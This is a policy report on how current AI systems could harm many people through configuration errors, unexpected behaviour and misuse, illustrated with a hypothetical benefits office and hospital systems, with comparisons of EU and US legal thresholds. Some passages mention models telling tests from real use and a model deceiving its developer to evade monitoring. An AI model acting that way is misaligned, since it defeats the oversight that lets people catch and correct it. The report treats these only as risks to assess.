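# Mass Harm from AI Systems Already in Use: Configuration Errors, Unexpected Behaviour and Misuse

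## What AI systems already in use are, and how they can harm many people

Mass harm from AI systems already in use means death, injury, loss of rights or financial loss that reaches very many people through one event or one repeated fault, and that requires no AI more capable than today's. This report covers the chatbots, coding tools, scoring programs and driving software now in use, whereas much research on AI risk concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Current systems can cause harm when someone sets them up wrongly, when they behave in ways nobody tested for, or when someone misuses them.

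### Models, systems and who controls them

A model is a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network turns inputs into useful outputs, and they then stay the same until someone trains the model again. A model does little on its own, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, distinguishes it from an AI system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is an AI system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

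When judging harm, it helps to also count the people and procedures around the software as part of the AI system, such as the caseworker who signs off a decision, the appeal form, and the engineer on call at night. A model that errs once in a hundred cases does little damage if a careful person checks each case, but it can do a great deal if nobody checks.

An AI system's instructions are text, usually supplied before any user arrives, that sets out the model's purpose, the rules that apply and what to refuse. Tools are programs the model can use, such as a web search, a customer database or a payment service. Permissions determine what those tools can access or change, for instance whether an assistant can only read a bank record or can also edit it. Safeguards are measures to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions, such as a filter on dangerous questions or a rule that a person must approve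 every large payment. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools with little human involvement. Bengio and colleagues describe agents for research, software engineering, robot control and customer service, and regard them as riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

Several parties share control of an AI system. The developer trains the model, and so decides what goes into it and which requests it tends to refuse. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor its use, update it or withdraw it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few developers. The operator, often called the "deployer" in law, is the organisation or person that sets up an AI system and puts it to use. Operators write instructions, connect tools, grant permissions and decide whether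 anyone checks the results. The user makes the requests, and often cannot see the operator's instructions. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, while a shop that runs a customer-service bot on another company's model is only an operator. Other people affected by the system, such as patients, pedestrians or benefit claimants, have no control over it and may not know that it is involved.

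Operators differ enormously in skill. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, points out that many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to update ordinary software and get its settings right. The same institutions also set up AI systems, and there is no obvious reason they would have more staff for that.

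Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot recall them, and whoever holds a copy can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors its use. Bengio and colleagues also credit these models with benefits for research and for organisations with less money. Operators gain some stability too, since no supplier can change a copy they have downloaded.

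### How widely people use AI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly audience at 1.2 billion people. CTV News reported that the figure was 900 million in late February, and that OpenAI said in July that its models reached more than two million businesses.

Microsoft instead measures the share of the world's people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 17.8% in the first quarter, up from 16.3% in the previous quarter. It was 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which covered Microsoft's next report in September. Roughly 5.3 billion people are in that age group, so 18.8% is about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI counts for its products alone. Both figures can be right, because they cover different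 months, OpenAI does not limit its count to people of working age, and one person can hold two accounts. An estimate of a billion users or somewhat more is about as precise as the evidence allows.

Use varies widely by country. In the second quarter it reached 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, compared with 13.4% in Thailand. In the United States it was 31.3% in the first quarter. A fault in a popular chatbot would therefore do the most harm where chatbots are common.

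User counts are a poor guide to which uses of AI matter most, because the people harmed are often not the users. Software is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants, and that some studies find programmers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with them. The resulting code can end up in a hospital's booking system or a bank's app, where a flaw can affect people who have never used a chatbot.

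In health, AI systems have diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, still thought them too unreliable for clinical use. A hospital can act on that judgement and wait, but when someone asks a chatbot about chest pain at night, no institution has decided whether it is reliable enough to use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that users increasingly turn to ChatGPT for current information, including about finance. OpenAI says ChatGPT receives about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but does not explain how it compared them.

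Public agencies use software to check who is entitled to benefits and to flag suspected fraud. Much of this software is older and simpler than a chatbot, and the claimants it assesses do not use it themselves. They can appeal a wrong decision. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities, and their errors can cause collisions, which cannot be reversed afterwards.

### Three routes to the same harm

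A hypothetical benefits office pays housing support to 20,000 households. Every month its AI assistant, built on a model bought from an outside supplier, reads each household's papers, checks them against the rules and prepares a payment, which a caseworker approves with a click. One month, 3,000 eligible households receive no payment, and some fall behind on the rent.

Perhaps an employee updating the rules typed last year's income limit into the assistant's instructions. The model reads every payslip correctly and applies the limit as written, so it turns down every household whose income lies between the old limit and the new, higher one. This is a configuration error, which means that a working model causes harm because someone chose the wrong settings around it.

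Suppose instead that the limit is correct. All 3,000 households include someone paid weekly, whose payslips show a running total for the year next to the week's wages, and the assistant mistakes that total for the week's wages. The office had tested it only on monthly payslips. This is unexpected behaviour, meaning harmful conduct that appears in use even though the operator set the system up as intended and nobody meant to cause harm.

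Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, or use with disregard for obvious harm. It could harm claimants even if the limit were right and the assistant read every payslip well. For example, a fraudster might discover that the assistant accepts changes of bank account by chat message, use personal details from an old data leak to pose as 3,000 claimants, and have their money sent to other accounts.

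The households go without their rent money in each case, but how to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. Somebody who thought to compare the assistant's instructions with the current regulations would find the wrong income limit in minutes. The payslip problem calls for testing on unusual cases, and no list of those is complete. To prevent fraud, the office needs somebody who can anticipate what a thief would try. It will need that person again next year, because thieves adapt to each fix, whereas the income limit only has to be corrected once.

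The three categories sometimes overlap. An auditor could fairly blame the office for the fraud, because it let the assistant change payment details without a second check. In that case the misuse succeeded because of a configuration error, and an accurate record would include both.

### How the routes fit the international categories

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Misuse in this report is close to that category but slightly wider, since it also includes people who mean no harm but ignore an obvious danger.

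Unexpected behaviour falls under malfunctions, which Bengio and colleagues divide into reliability challenges and loss of control. Reliability challenges are failures such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. On the evidence they had, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Mass harm does not require loss of control. Misreading one payslip is a minor reliability failure, but it becomes serious when a system makes the same mistake 3,000 times.

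None of the three categories is specifically for configuration errors. Malfunctions are the closest, because nobody intends the harm, but the word suggests a broken machine, and a system given the wrong income limit isn't broken. Anyone who uses the categories as a checklist could therefore miss these errors. An office could test its model for reliability, get excellent results, and still refuse people who are entitled to help because the income limit is wrong.

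Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. (The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Such effects may reach more people than any accident could, but they build up gradually and don't come from a single event or repeated fault, so they don't count as mass harm here. One of them, "automation bias", is still directly relevant to all three routes. It is the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, and it is a good reason to doubt that a caseworker who approves hundreds of payments a day would have caught any of the failures in the benefits office.

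The international categories are also narrower than the three routes. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leave out narrow systems, such as a program trained only to score benefit claims. Loss of rights often involves bias and privacy, which their 2025 edition covered but their 2026 edition drops.

### Why the question stands apart from future progress

Most safety assessment begins when a developer has a new model to release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risk as they build more capable models. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Assessing models at this stage makes sense because new abilities bring new dangers,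 and a developer has the most control over a model before anyone else has it.

The problems in the benefits office all arose without a new model. A routine update introduced the wrong limit, the payslip problem came from a group of claimants the office had not considered, and the fraud followed a data leak elsewhere. None of these would prompt a developer to test its model again. Settings, users and surroundings change every day, but an assessment done at release describes the model as it was then, under test conditions. Even that description may be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues find that results before release do not reliably predict performance in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

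After release, developers collect feedback, track performance and make corrections, sometimes by training the model further. The model behind a product may therefore change while the product's name stays the same. Better tools or more computing time can also improve a system's performance without changing its weights.

Halting AI progress would not be enough to prevent these harms either. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* distinguishes six activities that a "pause" on AI might cover, including training bigger models, expanding deployment and continuing to serve existing models. Stopping only the training would allow the other two to continue. According to the essay, companies might compete even harder for customers during the pause, which would push today's models into new settings faster.

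The essay describes the failures of current models as "bounded", meaning that a model may carry out a task too literally, or pursue it by means the user would plainly have refused, but does not covertly work towards an unrelated goal. The essay presents this as an impression and does not try to prove it. Even so, it concludes that bounded failures may do extreme harm as AI systems move into high-stakes settings. If that is right, an ordinary mistake in such a setting could harm many people even if the model has no hostile aim.

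The same essay makes part of a serious case that wide use can reduce these risks. When a system is widely released, millions of people can notice its failures, whereas failures in closed settings such as national security are more likely to go unnoticed. If failures are bounded, two models will not collude, so one can usefully monitor the other. On this view, a model that stays the same should become safer over time as people find and fix its faults.

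Whether a fault harms many people depends a good deal on how visible it is. When a chatbot gives an absurd answer, someone soon posts a screenshot. But if a wrong income limit cuts off housing support for 3,000 households, each one gets a letter and has no way of knowing that the others were affected.

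## Deciding what counts as mass harm and what it means to hold capability fixed

Two choices that people often make without noticing can each change the answer to whether today's AI systems could cause mass harm from a clear yes to a clear no. The first is how much harm, and what kind, counts as mass harm. The second is what "no more capable model" rules out, since an existing model can still get new tools, more computing time or more users.

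Suppose a national benefits agency's AI assistant wrongly stops paying benefits to 200,000 people. They lose an average of $900 a month, and the agency takes three months to find the fault, so it withholds $540 million in all. The fault kills nobody directly, but some people lose their homes and others skip medicine they can no longer afford.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for a "serious incident". It defines one as any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces and interprets this definition.

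Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened in the same form without the incident. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a physician makes the wrong diagnosis as a result. If a claimant died because the agency had stopped the money for their medicine, that one death could make the benefits case a serious incident.

Without a death, the error would probably have to qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission counts only breaches that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives no number for "large", but 200,000 people would surely be enough. Identifying the EU duty that the agency broke is harder, because benefit rules are mostly national. All three of the Commission's examples involve unequal treatment of groups. One is a credit-scoring system that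 shuts out people from certain neighbourhoods. An assistant would closely resemble these examples if it cut off benefits mainly for one ethnic group, but not if it misread everybody's payslips equally badly.

The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected errors by a system's users. If an agency employee had typed the wrong income limit into the assistant's instructions, that exclusion might apply. A configuration error could then go unreported no matter how many people it hurt.

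The Act also uses the term "widespread infringement", which requires the harm to reach people in at least two other member states, or to occur at the same time in at least three. A national agency could cut off 200,000 people, or nearly everyone it pays, without meeting that test.

The Commission's draft concerns "high-risk" systems, which include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, but left the definition of a serious incident unchanged.

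American states have chosen numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes the simple scoring programs that many public agencies use. The model must also do one of the following:

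- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The benefits case does not qualify, even if the assistant runs on a frontier model, because stopping a payment by mistake isn't on the list and theft requires intent. It still wouldn't qualify after the loss passed $1 billion, which at $180 million a month would happen during the sixth month. If an unsupervised agent had tricked the same people out of the same money, the case could have counted once the total was high enough.

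California uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for the events that developers must report. The term covers catastrophic harm that has occurred, as well as any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or altering its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception of this kind is the only event on the list that counts even if no one has been harmed.

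New York started with a different threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Unlike California's law, this version did not require all the harm to come from a single incident.

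The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced those definitions with California's. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also excludes a fall in the value of shares from property loss, so such a fall after an AI failure can't reach the $1 billion threshold by itself.

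| Legal test | Harm required | Other main conditions | Does the benefits case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, serious incident | One death, or another listed harm | The AI system leads to the harm directly or indirectly | Yes, if a death follows; otherwise arguable |
| EU, widespread infringement | Harm to people's collective interests | Several member states | No |
| California and New York (2026 text), catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Single incident, frontier model, listed conduct | No |
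| California and New York (2026 text), critical safety incident | Usually actual death, injury or catastrophe | Frontier model; deception of the developer can count without harm | No |
| New York (2025 text), critical harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | Frontier model; a weapon or conduct resembling a crime | Almost certainly not |
| New York (2025 text), safety incident | Critical harm, or evidence that its risk has risen | Listed events, such as theft of weights | Almost certainly not |

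The state laws' narrow definition of catastrophe is reasonable for their purpose, because they place duties on a few large developers who cannot easily foresee a benefits agency's payment error. But anyone who used that definition to judge the risk from current AI would conclude that 200,000 people losing their income was not a catastrophe.

### What falls below or outside the thresholds

Harm is easiest to miss when it is spread thinly over many people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot whose bad medical advice raises each user's chance of dying in a given year by one in a million. That would cause about 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times California's threshold, but no single incident would account for them. Under the EU's definition, one indirectly caused death is enough, but somebody would have to show that a particular person would have lived without the advice.

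The benefits case has the same problem. If about 1% of people die in an ordinary year, about 500 of the 200,000 claimants would die within three months anyway. If the loss of income raised that number by a tenth, there would be 50 extra deaths, one short of California's threshold. A statistician might detect the rise, but nobody could say which 50 of the 550 people would otherwise have survived.

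*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or many separate deployments. The agency's error could count as one incident or 200,000, and under a law that requires a "single incident", the losses can be added together only if it counts as one. Treating it as one makes more sense, since a single correction would have spared everyone.

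The American definitions measure harm to people in deaths, serious injuries and dollars, with no separate category for loss of rights. Money is a poor measure of that loss. A $900 payment that is trivial to a bank may be all that keeps a family housed, and some wrongful decisions, such as a false accusation of fraud, can do lasting damage even if the person gets the money back.

New York and California also narrowed their coverage of near misses, even as their casualty thresholds became more inclusive. New York's 2025 text covered theft of a model's weights, serious failures of safety controls and a model acting on its own initiative, provided the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the 2026 text, stolen weights count only after someone has died or suffered bodily injury. An early draft of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according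 to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and later amendments limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. The EU's definition also rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Anyone estimating the chance of a disaster needs to know how often near misses happen, even though a near miss isn't itself mass harm.

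The numbers themselves have little justification. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of the AI developer Anthropic's safety framework, published in 2023, which gave as examples of catastrophe thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused" by a model. Kasirzadeh objected that nobody had justified these figures and that companies could argue for whichever threshold spared them stricter rules. The objection also applies to the laws, since neither state's definition gives a reason for its threshold. Treating $1 billion in damage as equivalent to 50 casualties values one death or serious injury at $20 million. The figure was $10 million in New York's earlier text, and Anthropic's examples imply something like $100 million per death.

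Kasirzadeh's other criticisms apply even more to systems already in use. The phrase "directly caused" excludes harm that passes through other people and institutions, and a definition built around one model can miss harm caused jointly by several models that are each harmless alone. Most of the harm in the benefits case is indirect. For example, the assistant stops a payment, a landlord evicts the recipient, and the recipient's health declines.

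For judging current systems, 50 casualties and $1 billion are still useful markers, if only because two states already use them. The list of qualifying conduct doesn't help, because it has no bearing on how badly people suffer. Loss of rights should be measured separately, by how many people lost something, what they lost and for how long. By that measure the agency's error is mass harm, because 200,000 people went without an important part of their income for three months.

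### What can improve while the model stays the same

It also matters what people can still change once better models stop arriving. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from advances in the base model, which is the product of a developer's main training and the standard training that follows it. Developers try to predict these gains when they test a model before release, but Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot anticipate everything people will build with it.

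Inference gain comes from giving a model more computing power while it works, so that it can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and then compare or combine them. Extra computing did little for earlier language models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results during training, made the extra computing much more effective, so the size of the gain still depends on how the developer trained the model. With enough extra computing, a small model can match a larger one on some tests. This narrows the gap between the best private models and open-weight models, whose developers have much less control over misuse.

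Systems gain comes from the tools, carefully written instructions or "scaffolds" that people build around a model. A scaffold is software that breaks a job into steps, passes them to one or more copies of the model and checks the results. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Most additions achieve less, and a typical customer-service bot can do no more than the model inside it. But an effective scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and others can freely copy its design.

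Asset gain requires something that the developer and its testers did not have. Goemans and colleagues give as examples secret lists of software flaws, unpublished data on dangerous pathogens, and specialised hardware. Few organisations hold these assets, and most of those are governments, so fewer people can misuse the result. Secrecy also makes the gain very hard for outsiders to measure.

Goemans and colleagues treat three further changes, including embodiment and continual learning, as likely to matter more in future. An embodied model controls a machine with sensors and moving parts, so it can injure someone if it misidentifies what is in front of it. Continual learning lets a model's weights change as it gains experience. Most current language models don't do this, partly because learning a new task tends to worsen their performance on old ones. A model that did could lose its safety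 training by accident, or because a user deliberately fed it bad data.

Diffusion covers the combined effects of wide use. One is monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same few models, so a subtle flaw in one model affects every organisation that uses it. Another is cascading failure, in which agents in connected systems such as financial markets react to one another's mistakes. Goemans and colleagues say diffusion can produce a "collective capability". That description fits interacting agents in a market better than monoculture, which spreads the same fault to more people without making any system more capable.

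These changes can also reduce harm. If the benefits agency paid for the assistant to check each decision twice, the assistant might catch the misread payslips, and the improvement would be an inference gain too.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

Holding capability fixed can mean several things, depending on how many of these changes one allows.

| Scope | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
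| Strict | The model and its whole set-up | The requests people make and the cases the system meets |
| Middle | The model and how widely people use it | Tools, instructions, permissions, computing time, data and oversight |
| Wide | The model | Everything in the middle scope, and how many people and organisations use the model |

Suppose the benefits agency has four regional offices, and only one uses the assistant. The model stays the same throughout this example. The assistant already misreads some payslips, but it only drafts decisions, and caseworkers correct them, so nobody loses money under the strict scope. The office then lets the assistant stop payments without approval, and 50,000 people lose their benefits, whom the middle scope includes. When the other three offices adopt the same assistant with the same permissions, the total rises to 200,000, and only the wide scope includes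 all of them.

The strict scope has the advantage of being testable, because an auditor can examine one set-up, record how it performs and repeat the test later. It is useful for deciding whether to approve a particular system today, but it isn't much help for a system that will change over years of use.

The wide scope is the most realistic. By Microsoft's measure, use of generative AI grew by about 15% in half a year. A forecast that ignored such growth would soon be too low. But an estimate that includes growth makes it hard to tell whether a system is becoming more dangerous or more widely used, and the two call for different responses.

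The middle scope is the best basis for judging systems already in use, and "fixed capability" refers to it from here on. It includes most of what goes wrong after release, such as a careless grant of permissions or a criminal's new scaffold, and leaves out anything that needs a better model. Operators also control many of these changes, so they can act on an estimate made this way. Similarly, New York's 2025 text required developers to consider in testing whether someone could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

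Adoption still affects how many people one failure can reach and how likely a disaster is over several years. It can also make a single fault more dangerous. If all four offices dismiss their experienced caseworkers, nobody is left to process claims by hand when the assistant fails.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a narrow task, doesn't fit neatly into any of the scopes. It changes the weights, so strictly speaking it creates a new model, and California includes the computing used for it when deciding whether a model counts as frontier. Goemans and colleagues class narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain. The middle scope should include cheap fine-tuning of an existing model, because people who download open-weight models can do this at any time, including to remove safeguards. A developer's large retraining effort that produces a more capable model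 falls outside that scope, as does continual learning once it changes what the model itself can do.

### Whether better models are still the main constraint

One might object that this attention to tools and scaffolds is misplaced because the base model limits what they can achieve. Goemans and colleagues take this objection seriously and give some evidence for it. They note that Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and that elaborate scaffolds can yield more when the model inside them is better. If the base model does limit them in this way, stopping the development of better models would also remove much of the danger from non-model gains.

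They reply that the minimum capability available to everyone keeps rising, so more people can do dangerous things even if the best results still require the best models. They expect rules for models to remain relevant, but want to supplement them with rules for systems, organisations and agents.

The reply is sound if AI keeps improving, but weaker if models stay the same. The minimum rises partly because developers keep releasing better models, and that would stop. Only longer computing time and the spread of good scaffolds would still raise it, bringing more people closer to what the best-equipped users can do today. These gains would probably slow eventually as people used up the easy improvements, but nobody knows how soon, and the models are already very capable.

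The objection applies mainly to misuse, where an attacker may need more skill than the model can offer. It is much weaker for configuration errors and unexpected behaviour. An assistant with limited ability can still cause harm if it misreads a payslip and has permission to act on what it reads.

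## Working out how many people one failure could reach

An assessor can work out how much harm a failure would do without knowing how likely the failure is. The sum assumes that it has already happened and multiplies four quantities:

harm = people exposed × share affected × severity × time until someone stops it

Suppose the national benefits agency pays 2 million people, and its assistant misreads the payslips of 10% of them. The $540 million loss is then 2 million × 10% × $900 a month × 3 months. Catching the fault after one month would have cut the loss by two-thirds.

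Time affects the total differently depending on the failure. The agency's fault hurts the same people for longer, while a faulty scan-reading tool in a hospital reaches new patients every day, so the number of people affected grows. Severity can also change over time. Someone who misses one payment may be able to borrow from a relative, but by the third missed payment the relative may have nothing left to lend.

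### People at risk and people harmed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people. If the share has stayed the same, the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 would include 1.8 million people in this group.

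These figures measure people at risk, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these users would have been in the same distress without a chatbot, and a good answer may have helped some of them. The count is also uncertain, because OpenAI is looking for a rare kind of conversation among a huge number. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Wrongly flagging one user in a thousand would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. Any missed cases would push the true number back up.

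To estimate how many of these people are harmed, an assessor needs the share whom the chatbot's answers leave worse off. OpenAI's published compliance rates don't provide it. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found the new GPT-5 model 91% compliant with the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. The other 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people a week, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being likely to produce bad responses. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A response can also fall short of the standards without hurting anyone. OpenAI estimates that such responses became 65% less frequent, but it doesn't give the rate they fell from.

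The 1.2 million figure is still useful for showing how even a small fault could matter. Suppose an update made the chatbot's answers slightly worse, and each week one in 100,000 of these users died as a result. That would be 12 deaths a week, and in the fifth week the total would pass 50, the number in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The rate is invented, but a change that small would be very hard to notice by reading conversations.

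### When many systems fail together

A common-cause failure happens when many systems fail together because they share something, such as a model, a setting or a supplier. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own AI system for ordering medicines, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the systems are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes no other more likely to fail, about 10 hospitals will have a failure each year on average. The number may be 6 in one year and 15 in another, but it should exceed 20 less than once in 500 years.

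If all 1,000 hospitals instead share one system, also with a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected number of hospitals affected is still 10 a year. But on average, the system fails in only one year out of 100, and that failure affects all 1,000 hospitals.

Most real arrangements fall in between. For example, each hospital might have a 0.9% chance of a fault of its own, while a drug database they all use has a 0.1% chance of a fault.

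| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance that no hospital fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| Separate systems, shared database | About 10 | About 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared system | 10 | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the middle case, the database accounts for only a tenth of the expected failures but nearly all of the risk that every hospital fails at once. The first two arrangements would look almost identical in an ordinary year's records.

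Hospitals rely on one another, so the harm to each patient is greater when many hospitals fail at once. If each hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day and 10 fail, neighbouring hospitals have to take 2,000 extra patients a day. If all 1,000 fail, 200,000 patients a day have no working hospital to go to. Multiplying the harm from one failed hospital by 1,000 would therefore underestimate the total harm.

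Sharing a system also has advantages. A supplier with 1,000 customers can afford better testing than a single hospital, and if that halved the chance of failure, the expected number of failures would fall from 10 to 5. One repair would also fix the system at every hospital. Whether sharing is better overall depends on how much worse 1,000 failures at once would be than 1,000 failures spread over a century.

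Operators can depend on the same components without realising it. Two hospitals may buy from competing suppliers whose products run on the same model. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that minor defects in such a model can spread to everything built on it. Even with different models, both hospitals might keep the same unsafe default setting, rent computers from the same cloud company or look up doses in the same faulty table. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed how widely one supplier's mistake can spread in ordinary software.

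### What monoculture does to decisions

Monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same few models. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop if every field grows the same variety. The usual worry is therefore a sudden shock, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing one algorithm can make decisions worse even without one.

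In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. When both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second name on the same list and is exposed to the same mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

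This proves that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

However, the same people can lose out everywhere even when overall welfare does not fall. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both should wrongly refuse the same 1% of applicants. If they actually both wrongly refuse the same 5%, the measure is 5.

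Bommasani and colleagues expected that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a general model gave mixed results that depended largely on how developers adapted it. Systems failed the same people more often when developers added a small trained layer to an unchanged model than when they retrained the model for each task. Two hospitals using the same underlying model therefore won't necessarily fail the same patients, and an assessor should check how each supplier adapted it.

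*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job rather than unfairly rejected. Still, applying to many employers with different models gave applicants much less of a second chance than one might expect.

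### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from several suppliers is a weaker defence against common-cause failure if their models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies. This suggests that operators who each buy the best model available may end up with similar errors.

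Tests of newer models have mostly given similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people was taken as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the panel was therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. People also disagree on many of these items, so a model's "error" may sometimes be a reasonable minority opinion.

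Voting did no better on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model managed 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't reveal which one. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Comparing models two at a time can hide how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all cases, and any two fail together on a quarter, as independent systems would. All three might fail together on an eighth of cases, on a quarter, or never, without changing the figures for pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise figures cannot settle the joint failure rate and tests this on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2%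 of the mathematics problems, although the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure shared by every model. But the gap is worrying because an assessor who relied on pairwise comparisons would have underestimated how often every model fails.

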